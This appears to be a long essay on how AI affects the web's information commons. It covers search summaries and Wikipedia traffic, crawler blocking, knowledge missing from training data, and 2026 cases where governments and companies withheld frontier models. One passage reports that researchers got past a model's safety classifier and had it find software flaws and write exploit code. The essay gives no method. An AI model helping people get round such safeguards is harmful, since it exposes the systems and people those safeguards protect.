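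For Wikipedia, the measured effect is smaller. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this delay to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German. After the US launch, average monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 (15.7%) for the English articles and from 624 to 557 (10.8%) for the German ones, although most readers of the German articles had no overviews. The English articles received 5.45% fewer visits than they would have if their traffic had fallen only as fast as the German articles' traffic. A comparison with French gives 4.82%. Across English Wikipedia, this comes to roughly 100 million lost visits a month.

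This estimate probably understates the effect of seeing an overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews on a minority of searches. But it is also less reliable than the experiment, because it assumes that English and German traffic would have kept moving together without overviews. By Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's own check, the result would no longer be statistically significant if the two had drifted apart for other reasons after the launch by much more than 40% of the largest earlier change in the gap between them. German traffic also fell by more than half as much as English traffic, so something besides overviews was reducing Wikipedia's search traffic.

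According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that the site's human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The foundation blames generative AI and search summaries, but a year-on-year comparison can't separate their effects from those of other causes.

In *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, Villa (2026) looked further back and found that views of 5,000 important articles in eight languages were 26% below their 2016–2019 level in the year to March 2026. Articles on mathematics, physical science and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, while those on people and geography lost less than 10% in half the languages. Chatbots seem to explain the pattern by subject, since they explain mathematics well, but not the pattern by language. English Wikipedia lost the least, about 15%, even though English speakers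 have taken up chatbots in huge numbers. Villa suspects that chatbots are the largest cause, but also mentions social media, apps and changes at Google, and does not draw a conclusion.

### From readers to contributors

Wikipedia carries no advertising, so it can survive with fewer readers as long as people keep writing it. Some older evidence suggests that writers care how many people read their work. Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that when the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, editors outside the mainland, who could still contribute, cut their contributions by about 43%. These editors had lost fellow editors as well as readers, so the loss of readers may not explain the whole drop.

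The strongest evidence that AI itself reduces contributions comes from the programmers' site Stack Overflow. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was 25% lower than the comparison implied. Something that affected programmers everywhere would have reduced activity on all the sites, so the comparison, unlike Wikimedia's 8% figure, supports the claim that ChatGPT caused the decline.

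Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that experienced users cut back their posting about as much as beginners did, and that the quality of posts did not change. The site was therefore losing more than repetitive beginners' questions. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead may well get a better answer sooner, but the next person with the same problem can't find that conversation.

Other communities have done better. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found a decline on Stack Overflow but none in comparable Reddit groups, which they suggested were protected by social ties. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI Overviews increased commenting in the Reddit communities they can link to. People may be more likely to keep contributing to communities where they enjoy the company than to ones they use only for answers.

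The evidence on whether ChatGPT has reduced editing on Wikipedia is inconclusive. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write its own versions of about 2,200 popular, recently created articles, then compared the articles it could imitate closely with those it could not. After ChatGPT's launch, new articles that the model could imitate closely did worse than the others by about 29,000 views a month. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

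The raw trends make even the result for views harder to interpret. Views of the articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate hardly changed, while views of the others rose. ChatGPT may have prevented a similar rise in the first group. But GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the articles it could not imitate probably included many about later events, and those articles may have attracted more readers for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

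Publishers that depend on advertising and subscriptions should be hurt by lost visits sooner than Wikipedia, but Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found no cut in newsroom hiring after ChatGPT appeared. The share of job advertisements that were for editorial work rose. Some creators leave platforms for a reason other than lost visits. Liu cites a study by Peukert and colleagues, which found that photographers whose pictures ended up in an AI training set left the photo-sharing platform at a higher rate than others and uploaded less, although they hadn't necessarily lost any viewers.

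### What crawlers cost Wikimedia

Wikimedia is losing human visitors and gaining automated ones. The automated visitors include crawlers, programs that read web pages in bulk, which AI companies use to collect training data. Crawlers and other bots viewed Wikipedia more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to Pew Research Center.

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) gives the figure that other writers quote most. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from Wikimedia grew by 50%, mainly because of programs that collect pictures for AI models. The figure includes downloads by people as well as programs and excludes article text, so Stanger is inaccurate in describing it as a 50% rise in the bandwidth that AI crawlers consume.

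Bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, so delivering those pages takes few resources. Crawlers read everything, including obscure pages that only the central data centres hold. Their traffic leaves less spare capacity for sudden human demand. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour.

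A member of the team behind *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, replied that Wikimedia was partly responsible because it had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade. Anyone who wanted the whole collection had to fetch it piece by piece. Mueller answered that companies also crawl material they could download in bulk, because they prefer one tool that works on every website. A bulk download would therefore remove only some of the cost.

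### Blocking the crawlers

Website owners can list unwelcome crawlers in a public file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed the file in tests in 2025.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues documented the first wave of blocking in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of about 14,000 web domains whose text AI developers commonly use. In one year, site owners barred crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training set, and from over 28% of the text in its most important and best-maintained sources.

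*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) extended the count to the million most visited websites in September 2025. It also covered 3,668 news outlets that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check had assessed for accuracy. The table gives the share of each group that blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

| Kind of site | Share blocking GPTBot |
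|---|---|
| The thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| The million most visited | 10.6% |
| Education | 9.0% |
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| News outlets, all | 34.2% |
| News outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| News outlets with mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| News outlets with low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

The most reliable news outlets are about fifteen times as likely to block as the least reliable. In FineWeb, a public training set, the share of text from highly accurate outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Training data in general has not declined in quality. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also scored samples of FineWeb for educational quality, and the share that passed rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

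In the newest count, from August 2026, Liu found that about 11% of 202,000 sites that rank highly on Google blocked at least one of seventeen AI crawlers. Nearly two-thirds of those that blocked Google's training crawler did so through a one-click option from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up. One company's settings can therefore change what AI developers may collect from thousands of sites at once.

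Blocking AI crawlers can reduce a publisher's traffic. Zhao and Berman studied large American news publishers, about three-quarters of which started blocking AI crawlers at different times from mid-2023. They compared each publisher that had just started blocking with others that had not yet done so or never did. Within six weeks, the blockers' weekly visits were about 7% lower. Some of that drop could be the loss of the crawlers' own visits, so they repeated the test with households' browsing records. Human visits were also about 7% lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

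The effect on a publisher's traffic seems to depend on which crawler it blocks. Lin (2026), another study that Liu cites, found that news sites fall in traffic rankings when they block OpenAI's search crawler but not when they block its training crawler. A search assistant that cites a site may send it readers, whereas the site gets nothing in return for training.

Google's opt-out from AI Overviews is a natural test of how much publishers want those readers. Until 2026, a site could stay out of the overviews only by giving up search traffic. Publishers complained that this left them no real choice, and Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to give them one. Since 31 August 2026, sites worldwide have been able to opt out without losing their place in ordinary search.

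Almost no sites used the option to leave AI overviews. Liu looked first at 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, because they had the clearest record of refusing AI. A week after the option opened, overviews still cited more than 99.5% of them. By mid-November, the share of highly ranked sites that went uncited had not risen, and sites that blocked Google's training crawler were appearing in overviews slightly more often than before. The only site owner to publicly report leaving is Zyppy, a consultancy that left for four weeks as an experiment.

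Eleven weeks is a short time, and Liu can detect only sites that withdrew completely. But the result suggests that individual publishers would lose out by leaving even when leaving carries no penalty in search, because a competitor would take their place in the overview. The third link in the loop is therefore only partly right, since many publishers refuse to supply training data but very few refuse the assistants that might send them readers.

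### Who gains from a closed web

Blocking, which is meant to restrain AI companies, can protect the largest ones because it stops future collection but doesn't affect copies that a company already has. For example, a company that crawled a medical website in 2022 still has the text, while a company that starts in 2026 is blocked from collecting it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text drawn from Common Crawl, a free web archive. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that were blocking Common Crawl by August 2025. Newcomers can still download those older copies, but they have lost the corrections and new pages that the same sites have published since.

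Established AI companies can buy access to content that newcomers can't collect. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. Google doesn't have to pay, because publishers let it read their pages in return for search traffic. Liu points out that rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic can't offer comparable traffic, so they must pay.

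In 2025, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models from scratch. Even at very low wages, each model's text would have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the model.

A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Suppose a model learns from ten trillion words, and people write a thousand words an hour for $4 an hour. Writing the text would take ten billion hours and cost $40 billion, which is 400 times the roughly $100 million it cost to train a model like GPT-4. The $1.5 billion settlement over books is less than 4% of that $40 billion.

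This is the cost of replacing the text, and authors would probably accept much less. Most people who answered a question on a forum were not hoping for a fee, and a publisher can sell the same archive to several companies. But even 1% of the replacement cost would add $400 million to the bill in this example, which Google could pay but a university could not. Paying authors would be fairer to them, but unless small developers got cheaper terms, fewer organisations could train a model.

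Noroozian and colleagues, a group of researchers and archivists who met at a European Commission workshop, say that robots.txt is too crude to separate a company's crawler from a historian's. Website owners who want to block AI companies may also block web archives, museums and scientists. The group warns that AI development could become concentrated in the few companies able to buy or commission good data. This is a forecast, but the licensing deals are an early example.

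These studies show people changing their habits and, in some places, contributing less, but they do not show sources closing to human readers because of AI. The fourth link in the loop, in which the assistant is the easiest route left, is still a prediction. But habits are changing quickly. Liu cites the web-traffic firm Similarweb's estimate that AI Overviews appeared on 43% of US searches by July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

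### Knowledge that was never online

An assistant can also lack knowledge that has never been available to web crawlers. Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies responsible AI at Cornell University, argues this in *Holes in the web* (Aeon, 2025). Most of his examples come from southern India, where he grew up.

Bengaluru can run short of water in March and then flood in May. A chain of connected lakes once stored its rain, and a community called the Neeruganti managed them for centuries. They controlled the flow between lakes, cleared silt, planted the banks against erosion, and advised farmers which crops suited that year's rain. Distant dams and boreholes then replaced the lakes, and many Neerugantis found other work. People trying to restore the lakes now often consult Neeruganti elders, whose knowledge is oral, in their own language, and mostly absent from the internet. A chatbot trained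 on the internet would therefore learn very little about how to run those lakes, though it would learn a great deal about dams.

Languages are also very unevenly represented in Common Crawl. English makes up 44% of the text and is spoken by about 20% of the world's people, while Hindi makes up 0.2% and is spoken by about 7.5%. English therefore has roughly 80 times as much text per speaker as Hindi. Tamil, Dennison's mother tongue, has more than 86 million speakers but makes up 0.04% of the text.

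Better crawling would not correct much of this, because the web itself is skewed towards English. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 50.5% of the million most visited sites are mainly in English, and that a sample of Common Crawl had broadly the same mix of languages as the web. In a second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (2024), Longpre and colleagues examined nearly 4,000 public training datasets for text, speech and video. The number of languages and countries covered had grown, but the balance among them had not improved significantly since 2013, because developers also kept adding material from the dominant ones.

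The knowledge AI systems lack is often specific to one language. Dennison cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, New Guinea and north-west Amazonia, which found that more than 75% of 12,495 uses were known in only one local language. A model may be able to give a plant's Latin name but not describe how people use it.

Even knowledge in the training data may not appear in a model's answers. Dennison gives the example of a dataset in which 60% of people name pizza as their favourite food, 30% pasta and 10% biryani. A model that favours the most likely answer may output "pizza" well over 60% of the time and "biryani" hardly ever. Peterson's model of knowledge collapse starts from the same tendency.

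### Missing and lost

Knowledge is missing from an AI system when somebody has it but the system does not, and lost when nobody has it any more. The Neerugantis' knowledge of water management is missing from AI systems. Dharan Ashok, an architect who revives traditional Indian building methods, told Dennison that the method for making one kind of limestone brick is lost, because the last craftsman who could make it died before Ashok could learn from him.

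The Neeruganti elders can still teach what they know. Once knowledge is lost, however, no one has access to it, and lowering a price or publishing a model's weights cannot bring it back. Loss is therefore the most durable form of exclusion, though it can happen without any company or government refusing anyone access.

These losses began before AI. The Neerugantis lost their role to dams, boreholes and the new crops of the 1960s, and Dennison accepts that older inequalities of power are the root cause. AI could speed up the loss of knowledge that AI systems lack if people stop asking those who have it. Dennison interviewed a senior manager of a farming chatbot that serves more than eight million farmers in Asia and Africa. Its advice comes mostly from government and research sources, and advice backed by a study is easier to defend if a crop fails. The manager acknowledged that the chatbot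 leaves out local practices that may well work, because researchers have not documented them.

The older practice may disappear within a generation if those farmers follow the chatbot and their children never see it. Nobody has measured whether this is happening. The chatbot may be giving many of the farmers better advice than they had before. AI can also help preserve older knowledge by transcribing and translating recordings of elders while they are alive.

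Some traditional knowledge is also wrong. Dennison's father refused surgery for a suspected cancer of the tongue and took a herbal remedy, and the tumour disappeared. Dennison still doubts that the remedy was responsible, and a chatbot that recommended it to others could kill people. Such claims need testing, but few will pay for it. SEVA, an Indian organisation, has recorded more than 8,600 local farming practices, but funders question their scientific basis and universities see little reason to check them. Untested practices stay out of the research literature, and therefore out of chatbots that rely on it.

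### Would collecting more data help?

For large languages such as Hindi and Tamil, it probably would. They have plenty of speakers, and plenty of books, broadcasts and newspapers, much of which could go online.

Bird (2026), in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, argues that there will never be enough data to build reliable models for most of the world's languages. Outside the most widely spoken, 90% have no standardised writing. "Never" may be too strong. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who learned from the same grammar book, word list and example sentences. But a linguist had to write that grammar with the speakers' help, and the ability to translate a language doesn't include its speakers' knowledge of fishing or medicine.

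Bird also points out that most people are multilingual and already get information in one or more of a few dozen larger languages. This makes exclusion from access less severe, since someone whose first language no chatbot handles may be able to use one in another language. But being able to use a chatbot doesn't put that person's own knowledge into the system.

Collecting the knowledge that AI systems lack raises the question of consent. Bird argues that taking whatever data one can find violates Indigenous peoples' sovereignty. A healer may be glad to teach an apprentice but not want a drug company to have the recipe, and some communities restrict certain knowledge to particular families or occasions. If a company records such knowledge and trains a closed model on it, the community could have to pay for answers based on what its own members said, which is closer to enclosure than training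 on a public physics paper.

Existing licences are not much help. Noroozian and colleagues explain that Creative Commons licences, the standard way to share work openly online, exist to encourage copying and don't let an author state which purposes are acceptable. Withdrawing consent later is harder still. The owner of a closed model could at least retrain it without the disputed material. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take the copies back from users, but the people whose knowledge went into the model can't have that knowledge removed from those copies either.

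A community can avoid that trade by keeping its recordings in its own archive and letting a model search them, instead of handing them over for training. Stanger describes a local historical society whose AI answers questions from its records and cites the box and folder for each answer. The society could end the model's access at any time and still open the records to anyone it chose.

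## Cases in which access to AI was withheld

Denial, the third of the four steps, happened several times in 2026 and involved some of the world's most capable models. In April, Anthropic kept a new model from the public because it was too good at breaking into computers. In June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreigners' access to two later models, and asked OpenAI to hold back its next release. Both companies had been turning away customers in China for much longer.

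### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to put the model on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview could also write programs that exploited such flaws, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards to reliably stop customers from using it for this.

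Anthropic instead gave the model to eleven large American organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. They were supposed to use it to find and repair software flaws before attackers had similar tools.

People outside the programme still got some of the benefit. When a partner repairs a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update gets the repair, including a bank in Lagos that has no access to Mythos. But partners can't repair the bank's own payment software, because they don't have its code.

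Six weeks after Anthropic's Mythos model first caused alarm, British banks still could not use it to test their systems, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that there seemed to be a political hold-up.

The White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were worried about security and a shortage of compute. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint". The White House's objection was not an order, but the next large expansion did not come until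 June.

Meanwhile, OpenAI offered European banks its own GPT-5.5, which Payment Expert (2026) describes as a close replacement. As economists would expect from competition, a rival gained by serving customers who could not get the first company's product.

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting partners by the number of people at risk is a sensible way to ration a defensive tool, but it favours big vendors and big countries. The hospital system of a country of ten million people would struggle to qualify. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a partial list from the *Financial Times* of fourteen countries, all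 friendly to the United States and none in Africa or Latin America.

### One model in two versions

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to selected partners for defensive work. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards.

The most important of these safeguards is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each conversation for dangerous requests. When it detects one about hacking, it stops Fable 5 from answering and passes the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past it still can't reach anything dangerous.

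The restriction on Fable 5 is close to what Howard predicted in 2023, that the public would get a narrow service while insiders kept the full model. However, Fable 5's users lose only particular subjects. A historian would hardly notice, but a security researcher without partner status can lose the capabilities that make the model worth buying.

### The executive order of 2 June

Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI the week before Fable 5 came out. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers.

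The arrangement applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including these models where appropriate, but made no such provision for hospitals abroad.

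One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. But the clause does not stop officials from using other laws, and the Commerce Secretary did so ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

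Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the directive a misunderstanding and objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

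Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the letter. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

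Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, so outside confirmation would be welcome. If the result is right, the government withdrew access to all of Fable 5's capabilities to block one that foreign intelligence services could get from a Chinese model.

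The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would be diverted (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a share of its compute. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the restored model was slightly more restricted than the one the public had before.

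### How foreigners fared

The June controls formally applied only to foreigners, but for the first two weeks they affected everyone equally because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, which cleared the listed institutions and their foreign employees. From 26 June, a Canadian could therefore use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank but not at a Canadian one. European officials complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington. US officials had also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

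Fable 5 became available again to Americans and foreigners on the same day, but Mythos 5 did not. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other domestic and foreign partners.

The bluntness of the first letter probably shortened the episode. Every American company that used Fable 5 lost access to it, so each had a reason to complain. If AI companies had already been checking passports, the same letter would have affected only foreigners, who can't vote in American elections and have few ways to pressure the Commerce Department. Companies may well adopt identity checks for good security reasons, but the checks would make a future restriction easier to keep in place.

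### A new use of export law

Governments have long controlled exports of weapons and advanced chips. Lutnick's letter treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export, although the customer of an online service never receives the model.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export office had published opinions that using software over the internet is not an export if the user gets neither the technology nor the source code. Companies relied on those opinions for years. Congress was also considering a bill to give the office power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the office already had that power.

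The geographical reach was also unprecedented. One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. He applied it to every foreigner in every country, whatever they wanted the model for.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The courts may never settle that question because Lutnick has withdrawn the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to (S&P Global (2026)).

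Under this reading of the law, the US government can order the owner of a closed model to cut off particular customers, which it could not have done with published weights.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's two models were offline. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to find potential threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

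OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders against cyberattacks and partners in other countries. It said it was accepting the limited preview as a short-term step because this gave it the best chance of releasing the models widely within weeks.

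The general release came on 9 July, after further government testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this and said that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

Both accounts may be accurate, if incomplete. OpenAI was free to refuse the request, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market, which put more pressure on it to agree.

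For several days at the end of June, most customers outside the United States could not use the newest models from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Competition had helped European banks in May, when only Anthropic's model was unavailable to them, but it helped much less once the same government was restricting both companies. Foreign customers could still use the two companies' previous models and those of Google and Chinese developers, so they lost a few months of progress but kept most of AI's capabilities.

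### Countries the companies do not serve

American AI companies publish lists of the countries where people may use their products. By September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). ChatGPT was also unavailable in China, RTÉ reported.

Anthropic extended its ban that month to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in a country it doesn't serve. A firm in Singapore with a 60% owner in Shanghai would lose access, even if it employed only Singaporeans and sold only to them. Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and help the intelligence services. It added that such companies might also use Claude's answers to train their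 own models (distillation) and then compete with American and allied firms. Security was therefore the main reason for the ban, but protection from competitors was another.

Some people in China get around the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Some Chinese companies have used Claude through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud, or through resellers who pass requests to accounts abroad, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic looks for these users with clues such as the time zone on their computers. These practices reportedly break Anthropic's terms of service but not Chinese or US law.

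RTÉ credits the absence of American AI products in China with encouraging Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop their own. By December 2026, a Chinese company was publishing the best open-weight model in the world. This is the strongest evidence that a country can recover from exclusion, though few countries have China's engineers, money and domestic market. Iran and North Korea have been on the same lists and have produced nothing comparable. Their people may still benefit, since anyone with enough compute can run an open-weight Chinese model.

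### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

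The draft has three exemptions or concessions that matter for access:

- Foreigners could go on using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas.
- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or published papers, is exempt.
- New open-source exports would need a simpler kind of licence.

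Lutnick's letter stopped foreigners from using a model on American computers, whereas the Chinese draft would let them use models on Chinese computers but might stop them from getting their own copy of a restricted model. The Chinese approach poses less risk of exclusion at first but could pose more later, because foreign users would have no copy of their own if China cut off the service.

Much depends on how freely officials would grant the simpler licences, because open models would fall further behind without new Chinese releases. Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

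### Four futures for middle powers

Countries other than the United States and China have to plan without knowing whether June's events will happen again. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes four possible worlds for them, which depend on how fast the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the lead that the top systems have over open-source models and other inexpensive options.

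If progress is fast and the gap is large, the result is "Chokepoint World". One company or a few build systems that others can't copy, because progress depends on huge amounts of compute and the developers have learned to prevent distillation and guard their methods. The United States has the means and a motive to restrict access. Security agencies push for tighter limits as the models' military uses grow, allied governments lobby for special treatment, and the public gets only weaker models. This is nearly the full form of exclusion risk, and Winter-Levy regards the events of June 2026 as an early sign of it.

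The names of the other three scenarios fit the remaining combinations, and each has its own consequences for access:

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Likely consequence for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The US restricts the best models, and outsiders fall further behind each year |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Outsiders depend on what the leaders will sell them, but have time to negotiate or catch up |
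| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Nearly everyone can get powerful AI, and the countries that adapt too slowly suffer |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Access is easy, and countries gain by using AI well |

A refusal does serious damage only in the first two rows. When the gap is small, a country that loses an American model can switch to one almost as good. At the end of 2026, progress was fast and the best open-weight models were several months behind the closed ones, which is closer to Transform or Die than to Chokepoint World. But Winter-Levy points out that the two variables are not independent. If more compute produces faster progress, it may also widen the leader's advantage, and a country could move from one world to the other through no fault of its own.

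Winter-Levy mainly advises countries to control something the leaders in AI need. The Netherlands, for example, has the company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, so the US government would hesitate to cut the country off. This advice helps perhaps a dozen countries. Malawi has no such company and is unlikely to get one, so its access to AI depends almost entirely on how good the free alternatives are.

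### Access to what a model finds

People who can't use a model can still benefit from its discoveries if the owner publishes them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, as the Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Outside mathematicians can therefore verify many of the results without using the model or trusting OpenAI.

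Anthropic did much the same in November with lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), an internal Claude model had found a new attack and results that support the security of some lattice systems, and Anthropic published four papers on these findings. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards, but the group expects others to improve the attack.

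In both cases, a closed system added to the information commons. This is evidence against Williams and Carvalho's fear that AI's owners will keep new science to themselves, but not strong evidence, because theorems are hard to sell and are excellent advertising for the model that proved them. A company that found a promising drug would gain much more by keeping it secret. Published results are also a biased sample. OpenAI's model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and outsiders can't tell whether the company withheld any other solutions.

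Some findings are known to have stayed secret, at least for a time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described only flaws that programmers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description, and promised to release the description once a fix was in place. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but anyone can check that the released description matches it.

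Security researchers have delayed publication like this for decades, with good reason, because a description of an unrepaired flaw is mainly useful to attackers. AI increases the number of flaws found. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and repairing them had become slower than finding them. Details now stay secret until the backlog of repairs is cleared, which may take a long time for software that a few volunteers maintain. The lattice attack needed no such delay because using it would require a powerful quantum computer.

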